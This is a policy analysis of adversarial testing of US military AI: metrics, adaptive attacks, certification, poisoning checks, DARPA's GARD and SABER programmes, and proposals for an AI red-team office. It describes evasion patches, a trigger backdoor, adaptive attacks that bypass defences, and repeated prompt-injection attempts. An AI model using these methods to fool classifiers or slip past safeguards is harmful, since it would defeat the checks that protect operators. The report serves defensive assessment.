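The effect of the reforms therefore depends on which controls the department decides are critical. If those controls cover attacks on models, the new process could repeat the tests every time a model is retrained, which seldom happened under the old one. If a shorter, automated list omits such attacks, evasion may get even less attention than it does in the guide's 120 controls. Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the construct's results, and that the construct suits cloud-hosted applications better than systems such as drone swarms.

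Greater reciprocity would make each assessment matter more. The Navy could accept a good test of the Army's classifier instead of repeating it, but it could just as easily accept a poor one. The guide tells officials to check that the evidence fits the new use, since a score good enough for counting trucks may not be good enough for choosing targets. Pressure to move quickly will make that check harder.

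Congress could also give part of the control to an AI office. Section 1512 of the House's fiscal 2027 bill, on deploying models rapidly, would have the CDAO write the framework for AI on shared platforms. If it became law, the office under the most pressure to deliver AI would help set the conditions for approving it, and the cyber institutions would lose part of their best claim to owning the defence. A classifier on an Army drone might well fall outside those platforms, in which case its approval would still depend on an Army official and on whether anyone had thought to test it with a painted roof.

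## Test methods that cyber assessment may leave out

Cyber assessors mainly look for ways into a system and list what needs fixing, while machine learning testers estimate how often a model fails against an attacker whose capabilities they have specified in advance. An official needs to know that failure rate before accepting the risk. Fooling the drone's classifier once with a painted roof shows only that the attack is possible.

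Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes the DoD's six phases of cyber testing. Testers establish the security requirements, map where an attacker could get in, and look for vulnerabilities alongside the developers. They then attack the system as an enemy would, and repeat both the joint search and the attack during operational testing. This suits software, where an intruder may need only one vulnerability and a patch fixes it. Bastian, the Army officer who manages a DARPA programme on attacking battlefield AI, drew a matching set of phases for AI security and noted that they did not exist.

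### Robust accuracy

Suppose a test set has $n$ images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with correct labels $y_1$ to $y_n$. Let $S(x_i)$ be the set of all altered versions of image $x_i$ that the stated attacker could produce, such as every version with paint on up to a third of the roof. Robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x';\theta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\in S(x_i)\big]$$

The term after the summation sign is 1 if the model gives the right label for every permitted alteration, and 0 if any alteration causes a wrong label.

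No tester can try every alteration. Instead, the tester runs an attack, which is a search for an alteration that works, and counts the images on which the search fails. A weak search misses alterations that a better one would find, so on a given set of images the count can be too high but never too low.

The figures in this example are invented. Two vehicle classifiers do equally well on 500 ordinary images, and a tester then attacks both in the same way.

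| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary images | 475 of 500 (95%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Correct under attack | 200 of 500 (40%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| 95% interval for the figure under attack | About 36% to 44% | About 87% to 93% |
| Entry in a findings list | Evasion possible | Evasion possible |

The intervals come from the usual approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured share and $n$ is the number of images. They account for chance in which 500 images the tester drew, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists. With 20 images, the interval for classifier A would run from about 19% to 61%, which is too wide to be of much use.

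A commander could probably use classifier B to count trucks at a depot, with some spot checks. Classifier A would be close to useless against an opponent who used paint to fool it. An assessor could add severity grades to the findings list, but a grade of "high" does not distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 60% one.

Shipp and colleagues, a group of government researchers, asked for this kind of measurement in 2020. They wrote that testers who want to quantify the risk from attacks such as poisoning must hold every attack to the same limit, for instance on the share of training data it corrupts. Testers must also choose targets at random, because some classes of object are easier to attack than others, and show that their results are statistically significant rather than report a single success. However, Shipp and colleagues doubted that a percentage was always the right measure, because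 one rare success can be catastrophic in network defence.

### Repeated attempts

Repetition can turn a small failure rate into a near certainty. Suppose that a prompt injection against an AI agent works 5% of the time, another invented figure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

or about 92%. A tester who tries the same injection 20 times has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of seeing no success at all, and might then report that the agent resisted the attack.

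Attempts are not always independent. A typical classifier given the same photograph 50 times will return the same label every time. Attempts against a language model are closer to independent, because these models usually generate text partly at random and an attacker can reword the injection. Defenders may also notice the failed attempts and block the sender after the tenth. A useful test report would therefore estimate how many attempts an attacker could realistically make. A cyber team that knows the logs and alarms can probably estimate this better than a machine learning researcher.

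### Adaptive attacks

A defence can look strong because the tester used an attack designed for an undefended model. Suppose engineers round the colours in each image before the classifier receives it. Many standard attacks calculate how the model's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. After rounding, a slight change usually has no effect, so the calculation returns zero and the attack fails. The classifier might show 85% accuracy under attack.

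An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, then check the results against the real system. The score might fall to 45% with the same classifier and defence. This is an adaptive attack, and a tester who leaves it out measures only how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

Published defences often fail this kind of test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. DARPA called existing defences brittle in budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). It blamed a focus on individual attack methods and "weak methods for testing and evaluation". DARPA had an interest in saying this because it was asking for money to improve those methods,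 but the later failures fit its diagnosis.

Good penetration testers already change their approach when they meet a defence, but to do this with a model they would need to know enough about it to understand why an attack had failed. An automated scan for known weaknesses would not help, because each new defence needs its own attack.

### Certified robustness

Certification avoids the contest between attack and defence by proving that no alteration below a stated size can change the label. In one common method, called randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and adopts the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then no alteration smaller than

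$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $r$ is about 0.58. Suppose a truck's roof takes up 600 pixels and a coat of paint shifts each pixel's three colour values by 0.3. The size of that change is about 13, more than twenty times the certified limit, so the proof is sound but does not cover the attack the Army is worried about.

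Certification is still useful because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If testers can certify 25% of a set of images against alterations of a given size, and an attack limited to the same size leaves 40% correctly classified, the system's robust accuracy on that set is between 25% and 40%. A list of findings has no obvious place for a proof that a certain failure cannot happen.

### Poisoning checks and retesting

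Evasion tests will usually miss a backdoor, because the test images do not contain the attacker's trigger. A classifier could score 95% on ordinary images and 90% under evasion attack, yet label every truck with a small yellow square as a shed. Testers can train a second model without the suspect data and compare the two. They can also search for a small pattern that pushes images of many different objects towards one label, which may be a sign of a planted trigger.

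Testers can estimate how exposed a training process is to poisoning by poisoning it themselves. They might corrupt 1% of the examples, retrain the model ten times and count how often the attack works, since training involves chance and the result can vary between runs. A cyber assessor would be more likely to check who could alter the training database. That check is also necessary, but it would not catch a poisoned image that an opponent posted on a public website and the programme downloaded.

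Retraining makes the earlier results out of date. Rerunning the old altered images is not enough, because the attack found them by searching for weaknesses in the old parameters. The new version might label all of them correctly and still fail against a fresh search. The retest should also include ordinary images. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Carroll's study, explains that techniques for making a model robust often reduce its accuracy, because they in effect stop it from using some patterns that help it predict.

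*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), a set of slides from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, gives three reasons to keep testing a system after it enters service: engineers will continually update the software, incoming data will drift away from the training data, and adversaries will adapt to the system's weaknesses.

### Tools from GARD and JATIC

The DoD has already paid for tools that cover much of this work. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme (GARD) sought defences against broad categories of attack rather than individual attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might have no bearing on security, so the programme tested its defences in realistic scenarios.

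GARD's researchers publicly released four resources. Armory is a testbed for repeated, large-scale evaluations of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a dataset for measuring how well physical patches work against object detection models. The fourth is a collection of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to building a defence.

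DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its planned final year, and nothing for fiscal 2025. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that some of the tools had gone to the CDAO, which DARPA considered its "natural transition partner" when GARD ended. Turek also distinguished between the cyber vulnerabilities that AI systems inherit from ordinary software and those unique to AI, such as misclassifying a tank as a school bus because of a sticker.

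The CDAO continued the work through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops publicly available software for testing AI, according to CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. Two Six Labs' *Open Source Strategy* describes how the company turned Armory into a JATIC library, with a release promised every quarter. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM built a version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for military needs such as drones and surveillance. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists a tool from the software company Kitware that alters images as a real sensor might, so that testers can compare natural failures with deliberate ones.

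JATIC's current status is uncertain. In July 2026, CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still listed the programme, along with four guides to testing models, whole systems, the people who use them, and their performance in operations. Newsroom America reported that when the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, the department announced that existing operational programmes would continue and public resources would move to a new website. The announcement named Maven and a data platform but not JATIC. By late November, according to Vincent, experts were urging the renamed office to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to provide.

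Tools like these lose value quickly without maintenance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 public projects and counted a project as inactive if nobody had changed its main code for 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive and the owners of one had closed it to changes. The inactive projects included CleverHans, one of the best-known libraries of attacks. The median time before a project went inactive was about 3.4 years, and the estimated chance of staying active for five years was 30%.

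An inactive tool may still work, but its users cannot count on it to run with new machine learning software or include recent attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues warned that an outdated evaluation can give a false sense of security. They also found that most of the tools focus on evasion, with much less support for language models and models that combine text and images.

These figures strengthen the case for cyber institutions more than they weaken it. Research projects often decline when the grant runs out, whereas a cyber command has a permanent budget and already maintains software. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on wanted governments to go beyond writing standards by providing testbeds or enabling audits. The DoD has had a testbed for years, so it mainly needs somebody with the duty to keep it current and the power to make programmes use it.

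### SABER and tests in the field

SABER, the programme that Bastian manages and that awarded the BAE Systems contract, aims to move these tests out of the laboratory. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks with complete control over the data and access to the model's internals, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The results may not carry over to the field, where the light changes and the target moves. DARPA's page on SABER describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

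Over 24 months, the programme is to assemble a model AI red team and have it attack two existing systems, a self-driving ground vehicle and a small drone. The team will combine physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would have to consider several sensors at once. The vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a patch that fools the cameras might not stop the vehicle. DARPA will also vary how much information the attackers have about the target, to find out how much this affects their success.

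Bastian measures the red team with a score:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, adjusted to a common scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters. If the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour but only 8 under attack, $P$ is 0.4. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack raises $R$, and the aim is to raise it by 40% over each nine-month exercise.

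An official deciding whether to approve the vehicle would learn more from $P$ than from $R$, because a rising $R$ shows that the red team is improving, not that the vehicle is fit for use. But the measurement is far closer to a machine learning test than to a list of findings, and it describes the harm in terms a commander cares about.

Nobody appears to have published findings from the exercises yet, and results are probably still some way off. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February 2026 that the agency might award more contracts, and in May Kitware (2026) announced one worth $4 million over two years to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

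### Whether cyber offices would lose these methods

The evidence so far shows that cyber assessment, as the DoD usually practises it, omits important tests. Moving the work to a cyber institution would not necessarily cause the same omissions, but it could if assessors replaced measurement with checklists or considered only attackers who break into a network, or if the specialists left.

Checklists are risky because an assessor with several hundred controls to check will be tempted to accept the name of a testing tool as proof of robustness, which the DoD's guide allows.

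But AI offices use checklists too. CDAO asks programmes self-assessment questions, such as whether they have selected performance metrics relevant to the task. A programme could answer yes without running any attacks. DARPA aimed its complaint about simplistic measures at machine learning researchers, not cyber assessors. Reliance on simple checks seems to come from large workloads and vague requirements, which an AI office can have as easily as a cyber one.

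A cyber office could prevent this loss by changing what it accepts as evidence. Its form could require the attack used, the number of images and attempts, the result with its interval, and the model version. Owotogbe and colleagues would add the exact version of the testing tool and the software it ran on, so that others could repeat the test. At least one cyber institution treats finding vulnerabilities as only part of testing. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, places AI red teaming within a wider discipline of testing and evaluation that software engineers have used for more than four decades.

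Threat models are harder to judge because each field overlooks some threats. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes a cyber exercise as one in which people with hacking skills usually try to gain unauthorised access to a physical or digital target. A team used to working this way might test the drone's radio link thoroughly without considering the roof.

AI testers often consider little beyond the model, and some consider only chatbots. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* criticises a popular definition of AI red teaming for covering only attacks through prompts, which excludes every model that does not work with language. It also notes that some experts consider prompt attacks closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. Bastian found that most academic work ignored both physically realistic attacks and the full system around the model.

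Sinha and colleagues make a similar complaint. Researchers who study jailbreaks, for example, often fail to ask whether an attacker could find the forbidden information with a web search. Researchers have also pursued small gains in an attack's success rate rather than asking what harm the attack would do. Cyber teams instead use intelligence to profile likely opponents' goals, resources and usual methods, and then imitate those opponents.

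Measured robust accuracy depends on the attacker that the tester assumed. Suppose a classifier scores 70% against an opponent who can see only its answers and 40% against one who has its parameters. A machine learning tester can measure both figures but may not know which applies. If a cyber team finds that an intruder could copy the model file from a contractor's server, the Army should plan on 40%.

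*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how testers can combine the two kinds of attack. They take the steps against the model from ATLAS and the surrounding steps, such as stealing a password or extracting data, from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Similarly, DARPA told a bidder that a group of offensive hackers could compete for SABER without expertise in physical attacks, because the programme would combine several groups into one red team.

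Sinha and colleagues want cyber teams to adopt several methods from machine learning, including randomised tests under varying conditions and ways of looking for rare failures. They acknowledge the objection that putting AI red teaming inside cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. They reply that attackers take whichever route is easiest. This is a good reason to test the whole system together, but it leaves open whether a merged team would report a failure rate or a list of failures.

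Merging red teams would also leave no one responsible for some of the test methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming is only a small part of the toolset that AI security needs. Certification is a mathematical proof, and retesting after each update is closer to quality control than to imitating an enemy. A cyber institution would have to assign people to both, and its existing red teams would give it no reason to do so.

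The loss of specialists is the least documented danger. There seems to be no public record of machine learning testers leaving the DoD because they were moved into a cyber organisation.

Knowledge of these methods has moved between cyber and AI organisations before. The seven people who called for random sampling and fixed attack budgets in 2020 included a researcher from an NSA cybersecurity laboratory and Bastian, who then held posts at both the Army Cyber Institute and the Pentagon's AI office. Bastian now runs SABER.

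A few such people are not enough, and they would be hard to replace because the field has no settled practice that a newcomer could learn from a manual. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) still saw many open questions about how to do the work after testing more than 100 products at Microsoft. According to Bastian, no DoD organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams in March 2025. Without such guidelines, a commander who lost the only two people able to design an adaptive attack could keep producing complete lists of findings, and the officials who read them might not notice the loss.

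## A separate AI assurance or red-teaming office

Few people know how to attack machine learning models, and training cyber staff to do it would take years. The military could instead gather the existing specialists in one office whose only job would be to attack the military's own models. The office would not be responsible for delivering AI products or defending networks. Most proposals for such an office treat its work as part of AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system works as intended, including under attack.

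An assurance office would have reason to look for weaknesses that no opponent has exploited yet. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI SECURITY*, describe an experimental Air Force model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It seemed about 90% accurate at first but was only about 25% accurate in field tests, because it had learned to detect missiles at an oblique angle and failed on vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed the model, but if it had, an opponent who discovered the weakness could have evaded detection by keeping its missiles vertical. A tester who measured accuracy at different angles would find the problem whether it counted as an attack or an ordinary fault.

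Specialists would also be better at judging how much failure to tolerate. David Evans, a computer security professor whom Siva Kumar and Anderson consulted, said that an attack on an operating system's protections should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. Siva Kumar and Anderson reported in 2023 that attacks on models with the best available defences still succeed roughly half the time. An official who held models to the operating-system standard would reject all of them, while one who set no numerical limit might approve every model.

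A central office might not have to be large. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Suppose that a thorough test takes two people four weeks and that each tester works 46 weeks a year. Both figures are invented. Testing every use once a year would then take

$$\frac{378\times 8}{46}\approx 66\ \text{people}$$

The office would need more than 66 posts if it retested models after each update, and fewer if it skipped low-risk uses such as drafting letters. A team of ten could test about 57 uses a year, probably enough to cover the most dangerous ones. Adding 66 posts would be a small increase to the department's cyber workforce of about 240,000.

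### What the proposals asked for

The clearest call for a new organisation came in 2021 from Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer who had recently studied adversarial machine learning at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. DeHenre's *Why the Department of Defense Should Create an AI Red Team* proposed one central team to assess the department's algorithms, demonstrate their weaknesses and recommend ways to make them more robust. The team would also be the department's single point of contact for universities, laboratories, allies and other agencies working on adversarial machine learning.

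DeHenre knew that the department lacked the staff. The team would rely on contractors and outside researchers at first, and pair them with officers who understood what a wrong answer could do to an operation. Those officers would learn the technical skills during their assignment. DeHenre hoped that joining the team would eventually be like applying to the Air Force Weapons School, a selective course for experienced officers. But DeHenre argued that the department had to lead and staff the team itself, because some parts of warfare "should not be outsourced or contracted".

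The proposal gave the team no power to stop a programme from using a weak model. DeHenre wanted the team to work under DoD authorities but did not say which ones, how large the team should be or where in the department it should sit. These omissions are understandable in a short article, but the missing details would largely determine whether anyone listened to the team.

DeHenre drew on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners had warned that decision-makers gave attacks on models too little priority. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* described such attacks as "related to, but distinct from, traditional cyber activities", because an opponent could attack AI in any domain where armed forces used it.

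The commissioners recommended dedicated red teams but not a new office to house them. Because experts were scarce, they suggested that the DoD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider government-wide communities of red-teamers who could work on many projects. In a footnote, they cited a stronger 2020 proposal by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues for an independent national AI red team. It would have brought together military operators, AI researchers and intelligence staff to imitate realistic attacks.

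NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* also recommended a full-time, senior official for responsible AI in each armed service and each agency critical to national security. At the time, only the DoD had a dedicated lead, and staff elsewhere typically did the work part-time as volunteers. The proposed officials would shape training and purchasing policy, but their listed duties did not include attacking models.

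Two years later, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, centred its advice on making a general or senior civilian the "champion" of AI testing, with authority to make changes across the Air and Space Forces. The committee took no position on the official's title or which organisation the post should belong to. However, it advised against simply adding the job to the duties of the Air Force's own chief data and AI officer, because testing takes separate expertise.

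The Air Force already had someone in a similar position. Since 2022, the commander of its 96th Operations Group had also been chief of AI test and operations for the service's AI office. The National Academies committee welcomed this but found that the commander lacked the authority to make the changes it thought necessary. Nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had that authority.

The committee based its hopes on an earlier success. A 2015 National Academies study had urged the Air Force to put one person in charge of experimentation, someone who "woke up every workday focused on how to get it done better". The chief of staff chose General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a group that was still operating in 2023. But the National Academies had a reason to praise the result of their own advice. Pawlikowski also already ran a major command, and someone in charge of testing models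 without that rank might not have got as far.

The committee also recommended an AI red-teaming "activity", which may or may not mean an office. Air Force testers would recreate the attacks the red team found and check systems against them. The two groups would have to work closely together.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for keeping cyber staff involved. The National Academies committee judged that strong cyber defence is the first line of protection against many, "probably most", attacks on AI. It thought attacks that require complete access to a model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But an opponent could still use camouflage or deception to corrupt a model's inputs or training data, and the committee wanted red teams partly for that reason. An office that handled only those attacks would cover work that cyber staff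 tend to miss, but it could not protect models by itself.

### The test group at the Joint AI Center

The US Department of Defense has already tried putting a testing team within an AI office. In June 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under its chief information officer to bring AI into military use, according to the Congressional Research Service. By May 2020 the JAIC had a test, evaluation and assessment team, meant to help the department assess AI objectively in operational conditions and "against realistic threats".

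Wired's *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems* (2021) described the JAIC's Test and Evaluation Group as a machine learning "red team" that would probe models trained elsewhere. The JAIC had just formed a unit to collect and vet such models and distribute them across the department. A red team made sense there because a weakness in a shared model could spread to every programme that used it.

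Jane Pinelis, who led the JAIC's testing, had been trying to persuade the Pentagon to take the defence of AI systems more seriously. Siva Kumar and Anderson credit the NSCAI's reports with convincing Congress to increase funding for the work. The testers evidently needed outside help to get money, and the commission that helped them closed in October 2021.

Two months later the department ordered the JAIC's merger with three other organisations, and the resulting CDAO began operating by February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). The AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary instead of the CIO. Pinelis became the department's chief of AI assurance, so the work continued after the merger and seems to have gained some standing.

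The group is harder to trace after that. The CDAO kept a testing division and developed the JATIC tool collection, but DefenseScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* reported that the CDAO's chief of test and evaluation, Jon Elliott, warned that qualified testers would be hard to find. The department does not appear to have published how many models the group attacked, or whether any programme changed a model as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group worked as a red team or mostly wrote guidance for others.

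In August 2025, the CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. An official told MeriTalk that the move would create "a powerful innovation engine", but the Congressional Research Service called it an "effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the JAIC's first director, said the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." Douglas Matty, the head of the CDAO, later left to work on missile defence, and DefenseScoop reported that a deputy would lead the office until the department hired a replacement.

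The CDAO's mission to accelerate AI adoption may be a bigger problem for a red team than the office's place in the hierarchy. A team inside the office could still be honest, but it would be independent only as long as its managers allowed it.

The JAIC's test team began while the JAIC answered to the CIO, so AI testers can evidently exist under a cyber institution. This is weak evidence for handing them to cyber staff, though, because the JAIC was a distinct organisation with its own director and mission.

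### Vacant posts and a council that stopped meeting

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives the best recent account of an oversight team within the CDAO, the Responsible AI Division. According to CDAO officials, the division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers. Because the division handles responsible AI broadly, including ethics and lawful use, and is not a red team, its difficulties are only indirect evidence of how a red team would fare.

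These difficulties are still serious. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the responsible AI plan the department adopted in 2022 were incomplete.

The department had authorised the ten positions in a 2023 memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move. This is the most direct evidence that reorganisation can harm an AI oversight team, since the officials themselves linked the vacancies to the restructuring. A red team with seven of its ten positions vacant might still run a few attacks, but it would probably have nobody to repeat them when engineers retrained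 the models.

Reorganisation does not explain everything that went wrong. The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where its different parts were supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, the month the CDAO moved. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

Officials from four of the department's components told GAO that they had faced problems during the lapse that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own oversight and had trouble finding out what others were doing. As of GAO's report, the council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

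GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations, which is encouraging, but GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

A red team could do better than this division, because a video of a drone repeatedly classifying a missile launcher as a shed would get a general's attention faster than an ethics checklist. But a red team's findings could also delay a particular programme, so that programme's managers might have more reason to leave the red team's posts empty.

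### The operational test office and the assessment team

Legal independence does not guarantee an office enough staff. In a May 2025 memo, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the statutory office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). Hegseth said an internal review had found that the office performed some redundant functions and others that the law did not require.

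The cut matters for AI because a 2023 directive gives the office a role in approving autonomous weapons. The National Academies committee explained that the Director evaluates whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The remaining half of the staff may still manage this for a few weapons, but they will have less time to question a programme's own results.

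The statute preserved the office, so a later Secretary can rebuild it without asking Congress to recreate it. A red team created only by memo would lack even that protection. Officials applying Hegseth's reasoning could abolish the whole team because the law did not require it.

Congress took a different approach in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which assigns the framework for assessing AI models to a cross-functional team. Such a team draws people from several offices, so it could include both network defenders and machine learning testers. But the CDAO leads the team, so the CDAO would help write the rules for judging its own products.

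The department does not seem to have announced the team's members or published a framework, though the team may be working out of public view. Even a good framework for assessing models would not supply the people needed to attack them.

### Leverage, neglect and reorganisation

A separate office's main strength would be its skill, but its main weakness would be that it couldn't make anyone act on its findings. Suppose DeHenre's red team finds that an Army drone's classifier misses almost half the trucks with painted roofs. The team can recommend retraining, but the programme's managers can reply that the drone is already late, and the authorizing official can approve the drone anyway. The team's report will matter only if someone with power over the drone has to read it and respond.

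The CIO could require the red team's results in every relevant authorization file, but the separate office would then depend on a cyber institution to enforce its findings. Congress could give the office its own veto over weak models. But a team of 66 people with a veto over 378 uses of AI would soon create another queue for approval.

A new AI office could also push AI red teams and cyber red teams further apart. Sinha and colleagues found that the two already work mostly separately, with different researchers, conferences and resources. With even less contact, the office's testers might have to guess which parts of a model an intruder could reach.

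Supporters can fairly reply that the department under-resourced its AI oversight teams and never gave the idea a proper trial. One division had only three of its ten staff, so its record is weak evidence of what a full team could have done. The shortfall may have been small, since filling the seven empty posts would cost very little compared with the department's $20.5 billion request for cyberspace activities.

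The reply defends the design persuasively, but it does not explain why the next office would be treated better. The people who decide the office's budget would be under pressure to field AI quickly, and its most useful work would be telling them to wait. Its supporters would need a reason to expect a future Secretary or Congress to protect it.

The same doubt applies to a team inside Cyber Command. If leaders do not want to hear about weak models, moving the testers will not change their minds. The move might even make the neglect harder to notice, because the seven vacancies GAO could count in a division of ten would be hard to see in a cyber workforce that is short of 24,000 people.

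Cyber offices are reorganised too. The department renamed and elevated its network defence headquarters in 2025 and is replacing the Risk Management Framework, while section 1502 of the House's fiscal 2027 bill could merge several cyber offices or functions. But the department must keep defending its networks however it reorganises, and no similar need protects a team that tests models, wherever it sits.

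Congress can offer some legal protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering had "impeded" the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. In the fiscal 2024 defence act, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. It could do the same for an AI red team, and also require the team to tell Congress each year how many of its posts were vacant and which models it had not tested. But a direct line to the Secretary is of limited help when the Secretary wants the office smaller, as the operational test office found.

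A separate red-teaming office seems possible. Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Intercept, and a red team of a few dozen people would be far smaller. The department evidently creates organisations when its leaders want what those organisations would provide, and so far its leaders have wanted autonomous weapons more than a team to look for flaws in them.

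They may soon have to make that choice about SABER's model red team. AFCEA reported that DARPA is also giving the team training and tools for attacking AI. When the 24-month programme ends, the department could build a permanent office around the team and avoid the slow start that DeHenre expected of a new organisation. If nobody has set aside posts and money by then, the team's members will probably return to the companies and laboratories they came from.

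## Dividing the work between cyber and AI offices

AI testers can find a model's weaknesses but cannot keep it out of service, and the officials who can block it may not ask for the right tests. One compromise would be for the cyber institutions to keep approval and incident response while a specialist AI test body sets the tests and supplies the evidence. That body could be a new office, a section of the operational test office, or a part of the CDAO that does not deliver products.

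The CDAO already leaves approval to others. In its readiness checklist, it refers programmes to the Risk Management Framework and asks who their authorizing official is and whether they have protocols for AI-specific security incidents. There is still no rule requiring the official to see the results of an attack on the model before signing.

### Who would do what

| Task | Cyber institutions | AI test body |
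|---|---|---|
| Policy | The CIO requires test results for models whose errors could cost lives | Writes the testing standard that the CIO's policy refers to |
| Budget | Pay for monitoring and incident response | Has its own budget line, which commanders cannot quietly spend on networks |
| Testing | Work out what an intruder could reach, such as the model file | Chooses the attacks, runs or checks the tests, and reports failure rates |
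| Approval | The authorizing official accepts the risk, sets conditions or refuses | Explains the results but does not sign |
| Response | The Cyber Defense Command contains the attack | Diagnoses the model and tests the repaired version |

The test body could let programmes test low-risk models to its standard and have its own staff attack the most dangerous ones.

### When the two sides disagree

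Suppose the test body finds that a classifier mislabels 25% of trucks with patterned roofs, and advises against approval. The authorizing official wants to approve it anyway because the troops have no other drone. The test body's finding on the failure rate should be final, since the official has no better evidence. The official should decide whether 25% is tolerable, because that depends on the mission, and should give written reasons. The test body could appeal to the CIO and then to the Deputy Secretary, who is senior to both the CIO and the CDAO.

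The disagreement could also run the other way. A model might do well in every test before cyber staff discover that an intruder had spent months inside the vendor's computers. The official should be free to refuse the model without the test body's consent, because a good score does not rule out a backdoor.

A missing test result is harder to deal with. If officials could approve a model without one, leaders could make the test body irrelevant by leaving its posts empty. If officials had to wait for a result, an understaffed test body could delay every drone in the department. One answer would be a deadline of, say, six weeks, after which officials could approve the model for restricted uses only, such as counting trucks but not choosing targets. Programme managers who wanted the restrictions lifted would then have a reason to ask for more testers.

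The operational test office shows how easily testing can weaken. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that after the 2025 staff cuts, the office's remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one rapid acquisition route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

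### How the DoD certifies cyber red teams

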